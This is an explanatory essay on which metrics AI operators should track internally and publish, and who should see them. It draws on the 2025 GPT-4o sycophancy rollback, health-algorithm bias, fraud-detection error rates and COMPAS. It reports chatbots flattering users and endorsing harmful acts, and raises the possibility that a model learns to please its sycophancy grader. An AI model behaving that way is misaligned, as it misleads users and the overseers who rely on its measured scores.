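# Internal and public metrics for AI systems: what each should measure and who should see them

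## Two uses of measurement: running a system and judging it

Organisations that build or run AI systems measure them to make them work better. A company with a chatbot counts how many users come back and which of two answers they prefer. A welfare agency with software that flags suspicious claims counts how many flags lead to a finding of fraud. People outside the organisation, such as claimants, journalists, courts and regulators, need figures to judge whether the system treats people acceptably and whether the organisation should be running it in this way at all. A figure that helps the organisation improve the system can be useless for making these judgements.

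Public managers faced a version of this problem long before AI. Behn's *Why Measure Performance?* lists eight uses that managers have for performance measures, including budgeting, motivating staff and learning what works, and concludes that no single measure suits all eight. The people an agency or company affects have a different use for its numbers, which is to decide whether they should tolerate what it does.

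### The basic terms

An operator is the organisation that builds or runs an AI system and controls its data. A metric is a quantity calculated by a stated rule from stated data, such as the share of rated answers that got a thumbs-up in the past seven days. "User satisfaction" is too vague to be a metric. Most metrics are proxies, or measurable substitutes for what people care about, as a thumbs-up is for having helped somebody.

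An internal metric is one the operator uses to tune, launch or manage the system. A public metric is one that people outside the operator use to judge the system, whether the operator publishes it or gives it to a regulator. The same number can be both, because the difference is in how it is used.

A rate is a count divided by a total, called the denominator, and the choice of denominator can change the result several times over. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. One test used 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as deception or self-harm. On average, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that explicitly took a side. The median model took a side only 1,432 times, so the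 same endorsements would be roughly 10% of all 6,560 statements. The researchers left out the other answers because an answer that avoids a verdict can still amount to approval, and their findings held under other definitions. Still, a reader who sees only "47%" can't tell which denominator was used.

### One chatbot, two questions

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions. It had also done well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their ratings and behaviour with everyone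 else's. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had only a vague unease to weigh against the good results. It relied on the results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a sound way to find out whether the change raised user ratings. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it believes helped tip the model towards agreeing with people. Judging whether the new version is acceptable to the people it affects requires other figures. An A/B test compares a version with its predecessor, and a version can beat a poor predecessor and still be poor, so somebody has to set a standard for what is acceptable. The people affected also include some who give no ratings, such as a partner or colleague with whom the user is quarrelling.

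Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring that second kind of effect. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who got the sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. In a companion experiment, 804 people read a hypothetical dilemma and a single answer to it. They again rated the sycophantic answer 9% higher, and it reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28%. These results are stated intentions recorded straight after the conversation, and the researchers did not ask the other person in the conflict. Even so, an operator that looked only at ratings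 would have released the version that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

A better internal metric does not close this gap by itself. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is probably an improvement, but it still relies only on users' judgment. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a study of repeated conversations about personal dilemmas, found that a majority of people picked the sycophantic AI when they had the choice, because the conversation was easy and they felt understood rather than because the advice was good.

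### Why good performance is not enough

Whether a system is acceptable also depends on its legitimacy, which no measure of effects will capture. Lawyers and political philosophers use this term for whether a system's power over people is lawful, justified to them and open to challenge. The operator needs legal authority for what it does and must be able to give the people affected its reasons. It must also treat them fairly, which at a minimum means treating like cases alike. Anyone who thinks a decision is wrong needs a way to contest it before someone who can change it.

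Much of this is already law for public bodies. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) ties the legitimacy of government automation to the principles of administrative law: legality, reasoned decisions, transparency, participation and review. It is less obvious whether the same demands reach a private chatbot, but the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks they can. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) uses a similar definition and counts ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users. The demands grow with the stakes, and a small influence on each of very many people can add up to high stakes.

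Suppose a benefits office installs software that makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers did. No statute authorised the office to automate the decision, the refusal letters give no reasons, and applicants cannot appeal. The improved accuracy is welcome, but it resolves none of these problems. Lazar separates three questions about any power: what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who has the right to hold it. (Lazar uses "legitimacy" only for the "how" question; the wider sense covers all three.) Good results bear only on the first. People under an unchecked power still risk wrongful interference by its holder, are not the holder's equals, and have lost their say over the terms on which they live. Lazar accepts that a good enough purpose can outweigh these objections without removing them, but only where no less objectionable means would achieve it.

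Some philosophers disagree, holding that the right to exercise power comes from competence alone. Lazar cites Richard Arneson's purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy as an example. On that view, good results are enough to justify using the benefits software. But somebody has to establish those results, and the operator has the most to gain from interpreting them generously. An instrumentalist would therefore want public performance metrics as much as anyone, but might disagree about what else the public must be able to see.

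Lazar imagines a state that uses its power for good ends but whose citizens cannot find out whether it keeps within its limits. Lazar argues that such a state could not be legitimate, because nobody can enforce limits they cannot observe. Publicity therefore requires that reasonably competent members of the community be able to determine that those in power are using it properly and have the right to it. The root idea in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), a lecture on how platforms govern their users, is that the governed can hold the powerful to rules, verify that they comply, and challenge them when they overstep. Metrics help most with verifying. An operator can count how many people received reasons, how long appeals took and how often they succeeded, but no count can establish its legal authority, which it either has or lacks. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes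 an architecture that meets every technical requirement but answers to nobody as "authoritarian efficiency".

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Both kinds of metric can become less reliable when people act on them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A central bank might notice that some quantity has moved in step with inflation, start using it to guide policy, and find that the two no longer move together. The popular version of Goodhart's law is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

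In a paper dating from 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His evidence was, as he admitted, mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, for example, elaborate precautions protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote count. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. An AI company's internal figures can become less trustworthy in the same way once a bonus, a launch or a licence depends on them.

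### What selection does to a score

Part of Goodhart's law needs no corruption at all. In the simplest model, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call regressional, a metric M equals the goal G plus an error e:

M = G + e

Let G and e be independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero. Because they are independent, their variances add, so Var(M) = Var(G) + Var(e). The covariance of G with M is just Var(G), since e contributes nothing to it. The best prediction of G from an observed score is then

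expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)).

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. On average, a high score is then due equally to merit and luck, so a case picked for its high M has an expected G of only half that M.

Suppose a team tests a hundred tweaks to a chatbot, and the best one scores 3 points above average. If the test's error and the goal have equal variances, the team should expect half of that, a true gain of 1.5 points. If the error has three times the standard deviation of the goal, its variance is nine times as large, and the team should expect only a tenth, or 0.3 points. In both cases the top scorer is still the best choice, provided the test is equally noisy for every tweak. The team can therefore use the ranking internally to choose a version, but a public report that treats the winner's score as a measure of its quality would overstate the expected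 gain by a factor of two in the first case and ten in the second.

An error caused by sampling luck is easy to correct by testing the winning version again on fresh data and reporting the second score, because the new error averages zero. Retesting does not correct an error caused by the version itself. For example, a chatbot that flatters users will get extra thumbs-up ratings in the second test too.

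The model's assumption of normal, independent errors is also optimistic. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Long tails make the strong form more likely. Harm can also occur when errors are negatively correlated with the goal, as seems to be the case with flattery. Suppose the error has twice the standard deviation of the goal and a correlation with it of −0.75. The same calculation, with the covariance included, gives an expected G of −M/4, so the best-rated version is probably worse than average.

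Deliberate gaming differs from the effect of selection, which appears even if everyone is honest and nobody being measured has heard of the metric. Gaming requires someone who knows the metric, has aims of their own and acts on that knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial, and link Campbell's law to one form of it. They also describe how the relationship between metric and goal can fail at extreme scores, and how an intervention can itself break it. More data reduces honest error but does little about gaming, because someone who games the first measurement can also game the second. Campbell put more faith in outside evaluators, having seen one catch teaching contractors who were drilling pupils in the answers to the test that set their pay. He also expected that using several imperfect indicators together would help, though he noted that another scholar of performance measures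 doubted it.

### The questions in order

Anyone designing metrics for an AI system has five questions to answer, and the order matters because each answer narrows the next.

1. What should we measure? This starts from the decision that the figure will inform, such as whether to launch a version or whether to allow a system at all, and it means naming the goal before choosing the proxy.
2. Who defines the metric? The operator knows the data best and also gains most from a convenient rule or denominator.
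3. Who sees it? A figure that only engineers see can be rough and change weekly. One that a regulator relies on has to keep its meaning from year to year.
4. Who checks it, and can they get at the underlying records without the operator's help?
5. What happens when someone games it? The designer should settle this before the first figure comes out, while nobody yet has a score to defend.

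## What operators should measure to run a system well

An operator needs different figures during training, before launch, and while people use the model. A company that makes its own chatbot goes through all three stages. A hospital that buys its software starts with the tests before launch and depends on the supplier for figures from training.

### From training to revenue

Training loss is the earliest metric operators have. It measures how badly a model predicts the text it is learning from, and engineers use it to decide whether a training run is going well and whether a bigger one would be worth the money. But a model with a very low loss may still flatter its users or invent facts.

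Chatbot makers then train the model further on reward signals, which are scores for its answers. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and their weights shape how the finished model behaves. A model can improve on one signal without improving much on another. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' preferences did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. A team that looked only at users' preferences would have thought the model was getting better all round.

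Before launch, the operator has to decide whether a version is good enough to try on real users. Offline evaluations and experts who spend time talking to the model both help, but test sets cover only what somebody thought to include. They also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that model, reported that the company's recent models were close to perfect on its standard test for forbidden content. The test could no longer detect small changes, so OpenAI built a harder one from long conversations that resemble real use. Software now grades many of these tests, and operators need to test the grader as well. When OpenAI compared its grader for factual errors with human reviewers, the two agreed 75% of the time, and staff who reviewed the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans. Such a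 grader can still rank two versions correctly if its mistakes affect both equally.

Operators use A/B tests to decide whether to launch a change to everyone. *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) requires metrics that can be measured during the experiment and respond quickly to a change. This favours clicks, ratings and return visits, and excludes anything that takes a year to appear. The operator also has to check that the test itself worked. If the system should split users evenly, but 50,000 end up in one group and 49,000 in the other, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 700 tests. The new version may have crashed for some users, and the system never counted them.

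After launch, monitoring helps the operator decide whether to investigate, patch or withdraw a version. Averages can hide higher rates on particular topics. In a 2026 study quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Rare harms are even harder to monitor. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. A random sample of 10,000 users would contain about seven of them, and chance could easily make it four or ten. To notice a rise in something this rare, an operator needs a very large sample or a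 way of finding likely cases first.

Complaints can alert an operator to problems that it isn't measuring. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes these emails as one of the first signs of trouble. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. Complaints are a poor way to estimate how common a problem is, though, because people who enjoy being flattered, for example, rarely complain about it. Complaint counts also make a poor target for managers, because the easiest way to reduce them is to make the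 complaint form harder to find.

Business figures, such as revenue and the share of users who return each day, help a company decide where to invest, but they don't show why people return. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits because they show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, which is plausible for many users. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab stresses that these are correlations, and lonely people may use chatbots more. Either way, heavy use is not good evidence that a chatbot is helping someone.

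### One main goal and a few guardrails

With this many figures, a team can nearly always find one that went up. If a change does nothing, and the team checks ten independent metrics that each have a 5% chance of falsely showing an improvement, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. This is a good reason to choose one main metric in advance. *A dirty dozen* (Dmitriev et al., 2017) describes this as the ideal at Microsoft, where the main metric has to be measurable in a short experiment and also indicate long-term value and user satisfaction.

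Everything else that matters can be a guardrail metric, which must not get worse while the team improves the main goal. A chatbot company might choose longer-term user satisfaction as its goal, and sycophancy and response time as guardrails. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) proposes that a team ship a change only if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is significantly "non-inferior". A guardrail metric meets this condition if the data rule out its getting worse by more than a margin the team set beforehand.

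Ruling out a meaningful drop in quality is much stricter than finding no significant drop. Suppose a company grades 1,000 answers from each of two versions and finds that 5% are sycophantic in both. The margin of error on the difference is about 1.9 percentage points, so the new version could be nearly 2 points worse. A rule that blocks only significant drops would let it through, which means a team can pass a guardrail by collecting too little data. A rule that requires the company to rule out a rise in sycophancy of more than half a point would block it, and satisfying that rule would take about 14,600 answers from each version.

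Each added guardrail also makes a good change less likely to pass. Suppose a good change faces ten independent tests, one for the main goal and nine for guardrails, and has an 80% chance of passing each. It will pass all ten only about 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require a pass rate of about 98% on each test, which takes a lot more data. A short list of guardrails that the company can measure well is therefore better than a long list that it will ignore.

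Not every guardrail needs to be a veto, either. *AgentX* (2026) describes a recommendation system that uses AI agents to propose and test changes to itself. A severe deterioration in a guardrail blocks the change, a moderate one sends it to a human reviewer, and some metrics are there only for monitoring. A chatbot company could borrow these tiers and write a sheet like the following before its A/B test begins (the thresholds are invented):

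| Metric | Role | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Users who say a month later that the advice helped | Main goal | Must rise significantly |
| Sycophantic answers in a graded sample | Guardrail | Block unless the data rule out a rise of more than 0.5 points |
| Poor answers to people in distress, as judged by clinicians | Guardrail | Block unless the data rule out a rise of more than 0.1 points |
| Response time | Guardrail | Send to a reviewer if more than 5% slower |
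| Users who return daily | Monitoring | Never enough by itself to justify a launch |

### Checking the proxy against real outcomes

The main goal is usually still a proxy, so the operator needs to check from time to time that it predicts what the company really wants. Netflix did this with 123 past A/B tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers took several possible launch rules, such as "launch the version with the highest significant gain in the old proxy" and the same rule with a new proxy, and estimated how much each would have added to the company's long-term goal across all those tests. The new proxy did better, and Netflix adopted it. Another operator can use the same method if it keeps the results of old tests, including those of versions it never launched. But the method finds the best predictor of whatever outcome the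 company tests against, such as revenue, even if that outcome isn't what the company really wants.

The best-known failure of this kind comes from medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software used insurance records to give each patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, patients with the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the score predicted their medical costs for the next year.

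The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The software was built to predict costs, and it did so about equally accurately for both groups. Among the top 5% of scores, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, because they received less care. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore underestimate their needs, even though the software did not use race as an input.

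The usual checks would not have revealed this. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap because they had medical records and could compare the score with illness, which the software was not trained to predict.

They then trained three new versions in the same way, changing only the target:

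| What the software predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, while the new version became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. (The study's more famous figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the gap closed. None of the retrained versions achieved it.)

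The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Human review had helped much less. Of the patients who enrolled at the hospital, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

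### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 was a different kind of failure, because some OpenAI staff had noticed the problem before the launch. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Good results for each change were therefore weak evidence of how the combined update would behave.

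Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe how the company chose the final version. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test, partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The testers who doubted it were from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They thought HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and gave overly extravagant praise.

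Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if nobody passed the concern on to the people deciding on the launch.

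OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users immediately complained that the chatbot was praising them too much. By Sunday the company agreed that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The older version that replaced HH was also too sycophantic, as Altman's public comments implied. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. An operator that relies on rollback as a safety measure should keep an older version that passes its current guardrails.

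Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination (made-up facts) and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. The safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to add sycophancy to its launch tests.

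By August 2025, OpenAI had results from a sycophancy test on which lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These results suggest progress, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well with the grader. The A/B figures are better evidence because they come from real conversations. Human reviewers, or a grader not used in training, would provide a stronger check.

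The same document shows why operators should set thresholds before testing. The main GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and for sexually exploitative content. OpenAI launched it anyway, explaining that another of its models had a similar score on the hate speech test and that its researchers considered the failures on the other test minor. Those may be good reasons, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them. But almost any drop will have some explanation, and because OpenAI hadn't published a limit before running the tests, readers can't tell whether it would have accepted a drop twice as large.

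In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with help from more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards for people in distress. It also introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. That same month, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest scorer for sycophancy when it left ChatGPT in February 2026. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI extended its blocking tests to internal use. Staff could not use the model until it passed an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System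 Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

A promise to take qualitative warnings seriously is hard to enforce without a record of how each one was handled. For each warning, the operator should write down who raised it and on what evidence, who decided to go ahead and why, and what result would show that the decision was wrong. Someone should check for that result a few months later. For HH, such a record would have shown whether anyone had mentioned sycophancy. Over many launches, the records would also show how often each team's warnings prove correct. If the testers who rely on feel are right half the time, the company has good reason to delay a launch when they object.

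### Who inside the company should see the figures

The product team will always see ratings and return visits. Safety staff need these too, because a jump in daily use can be an early sign of unhealthy attachment. They also need to read conversations, with privacy protections, as well as summaries. The product team should see the guardrail metrics as often as its growth figures, because a quarterly safety number is unlikely to influence weekly decisions.

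Access is of limited use without the authority to act. Someone who doesn't answer to the product team should be able to stop a launch when a guardrail fails, and only a named senior executive should be able to overrule them. Nobody's bonus should depend on the guardrail metrics alone, for the reasons Campbell gave. This includes safety staff, because they often choose the tests and graders.

A company's board can't follow hundreds of metrics, so it needs a few that keep the same definition from year to year, along with every failed guardrail and every overruled warning. The head of safety should present these directly, because executives who approved a launch have an interest in how the board hears about it. The board also needs members who are free to act on bad news. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, only two of the 11 board members of OpenAI's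 controlling nonprofit do not also sit on the board of its for-profit arm. Most of the people reading the safety figures also have duties to investors, though the overlap doesn't prove that the board ignores those figures.

Outsiders may eventually read an operator's internal records. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records in June 2026 on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. A cautious company might respond by writing less down, or even by no longer measuring some harms, but it would then lose the figures it needs to find and fix them.

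## What the public and regulators need to know

The attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI's records will find figures that the company chose for its own decisions, such as which version to launch. Regulators and the public have other decisions to make, and those decisions determine which figures they need.

### Who decides what

A system's users are often not the people it affects most. *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (O'Reilly, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Peter Norvig on software that recommends whether to release a defendant on bail. The judge is the user, but the accused, their family and possible victims also have a stake, as does society, which has to live with the resulting level of imprisonment. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026), the corporate reporting specialists Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that a single report will not satisfy every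 reader, because investors, governments and campaigners use reports to make different decisions.

Consider a welfare agency that buys software to flag claims for fraud investigation:

| Who | What they decide | Figures they need |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers (the users) | How far to trust a flag | Share of flagged claims that prove fraudulent |
| Claimants | Whether to appeal | Share of appeals upheld, and how long they take |
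| Investors in the software company | Whether to buy or sell its shares | Revenue from the product, and errors that could cost it contracts or lawsuits |
| Legislators | Whether to allow such systems, and within what limits | Outcomes compared with the old process; errors by type and by group |
| Regulators | Whether to investigate or stop this system | Incidents, and compliance with stated limits |

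Most of these figures are hard to interpret without a second figure for comparison. If a system recovered $3 million in payments, readers also need an estimate of what caseworkers would have recovered without it. A system with ten incidents in a year may be safer than one with five if it handled four times as many claims.

Appeal figures are especially easy to misread. Suppose the agency wrongly flags 3,500 honest people, 200 of them appeal, and 160 win. The 80% success rate can overstate how often the agency is wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 160 corrections understate the number of mistakes, since 3,300 of the people wrongly flagged never appealed. Readers need to know how many people could have appealed, how many did, and how many won.

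Stated limits make the other figures easier to judge. If the agency has promised that at least half of its flags will be correct, anyone can see that a rate of 30% breaks that promise.

### Materiality

An operator could publish thousands of figures and make the few that matter hard to find. Accountants and securities lawyers address this problem with the concept of materiality. According to Allison-Hope and Wallace, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users.

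US securities law applies this idea to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would view it as important. If an event is uncertain, courts weigh its probability against its magnitude. In the simplest version of that calculation, a 1% chance of losing $500 million matters about as much as a certain loss of $5 million.

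Whether a fact is material depends on the reader. Suppose the software company earns $2 million a year from the welfare agency, out of total revenue of $5 billion. Its investors could reasonably ignore the whole contract, including the 3,500 honest people the software wrongly flags, but those people could not ignore it, and neither could a legislator deciding whether to renew the programme.

Strauss and colleagues want public companies to report material AI incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, within four business days. Companies have had to do this for cyberattacks since 2023. The proposal would fill a gap. The researchers collected 7,856 AI-related notices of significant events that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025, and found that almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results.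 But their proposed test is whether an incident affects the company's operations, customers or financial results. In the welfare example the customer is the agency, so an error could ruin a claimant without meeting the test.

Some companies have accepted wider duties. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with its stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. To judge how well it does so, outsiders would need to know what is material to the people affected.

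A percentage alone is a poor test of whether a problem matters when a system has a very large number of users. For example, the 0.07% of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania amounted to an estimated 560,000 people. Regulators that set reporting thresholds should therefore set one for the number of people affected and another for the percentage.

### Counting errors in a fraud system

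Suppose the welfare agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The system flags 5,000 claims, including 1,500 of the fraudulent ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 94,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The system classified 96,000 claims correctly, so the agency could truthfully announce that it is 96% accurate. That figure is nearly worthless because 98% of claims are honest, so a system that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

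Readers learn more from these rates:

- Recall is the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags: 1,500 / 2,000 = 75%.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent: 1,500 / 5,000 = 30%. The other 70% are honest.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the system flags: 3,500 / 98,000 = 3.6%.

The 70% and the 3.6% are the same 3,500 claims divided by different totals. A caseworker opening a file needs the 70%, because it means the claimant is probably honest. An honest person about to apply needs the 3.6%, which is their chance of being investigated. If the agency published only the lower figure, many readers would assume a flag is strong evidence of guilt.

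The agency can calculate precision from its investigations, but it can't calculate recall that way, because nobody investigated the 95,000 claims that the system passed. To estimate how much fraud the system missed, the agency has to investigate a random sample of those claims. A sample of 1,000 would contain about five fraudulent claims, and finding five would be consistent with a recall from about 58% to 91% (at 95% confidence). A sample of 10,000 would narrow this range to roughly 70% to 80%. Anyone who publishes a recall figure should also publish the size of the sample used to estimate it.

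### Equal precision, unequal burdens

Suppose the claimants fall into two groups. Group A makes 80,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and Group B makes 20,000, of which 6% are fraudulent. The system has the same precision and the same recall for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 800 | 1,200 |
| Honest claims | 79,200 | 18,800 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 600 | 900 |
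| Honest claims flagged | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 11.2% |

The agency could truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable in both groups and that fraudsters in both groups are equally likely to be caught. Yet an honest claimant in Group B is more than six times as likely to be investigated as one in Group A.

This gap follows from arithmetic, and would appear even if nobody involved were prejudiced. Let N be the number of claims in a group and p its base rate, meaning the share of its claims that are fraudulent. The system flags recall × pN fraudulent claims. For each of those, it also flags (1 − precision) / precision honest claims, which at 30% precision is 2.33. The group has (1 − p)N honest claims in total, so dividing the honest claims flagged by this total gives

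false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to analyse software that predicts reoffending. In the welfare example, only the first factor differs between the groups. It is 1/99 for Group A and 6/94 for Group B:

Group A: 0.0101 × 2.33 × 0.75 = 1.8%

Group B: 0.0638 × 2.33 × 0.75 = 11.2%

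When base rates differ, all three rates can be equal only in special cases, such as a system that never flags an honest person.

The agency could close the gap in false positive rates, but doing so would create other problems. If it ignored a random 84% of the flags in Group B, precision there would stay at 30% and the false positive rate would fall to 1.8%, but the agency would catch only about 12% of the fraud in that group. If a redesigned system instead had a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 3.6% in both groups, a flag would be correct 57% of the time in Group B and 17.5% of the time in Group A, so people in Group A would face investigation on much weaker evidence.

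### The COMPAS dispute

The same arithmetic explains the argument about COMPAS, Northpointe's software for scoring defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-scoring defendants in each group reoffended.

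Chouldechova examined ProPublica's published data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants in Broward County, Florida, including whether they reoffended within two years. Northpointe was right that precision was about equal for the two groups, and ProPublica was right that error rates differed. Some critics argued that ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but a large gap in error rates remained at the higher cutoff they preferred.

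In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. The first factor in the identity is therefore 0.51 / 0.49 = 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.39 / 0.61 = 0.64 for White defendants. Even with equal precision and recall for the two groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The rest of the gap that ProPublica found reflects higher recall for Black defendants, meaning that COMPAS flagged a larger share of those who reoffended.

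Each side had chosen the figure that suits a particular decision. A judge looking at a high score needs the precision, which is how often high scores are right. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, which is the chance of getting a high score anyway. The identity shows why COMPAS could not satisfy both, but it doesn't show that using COMPAS was fair.

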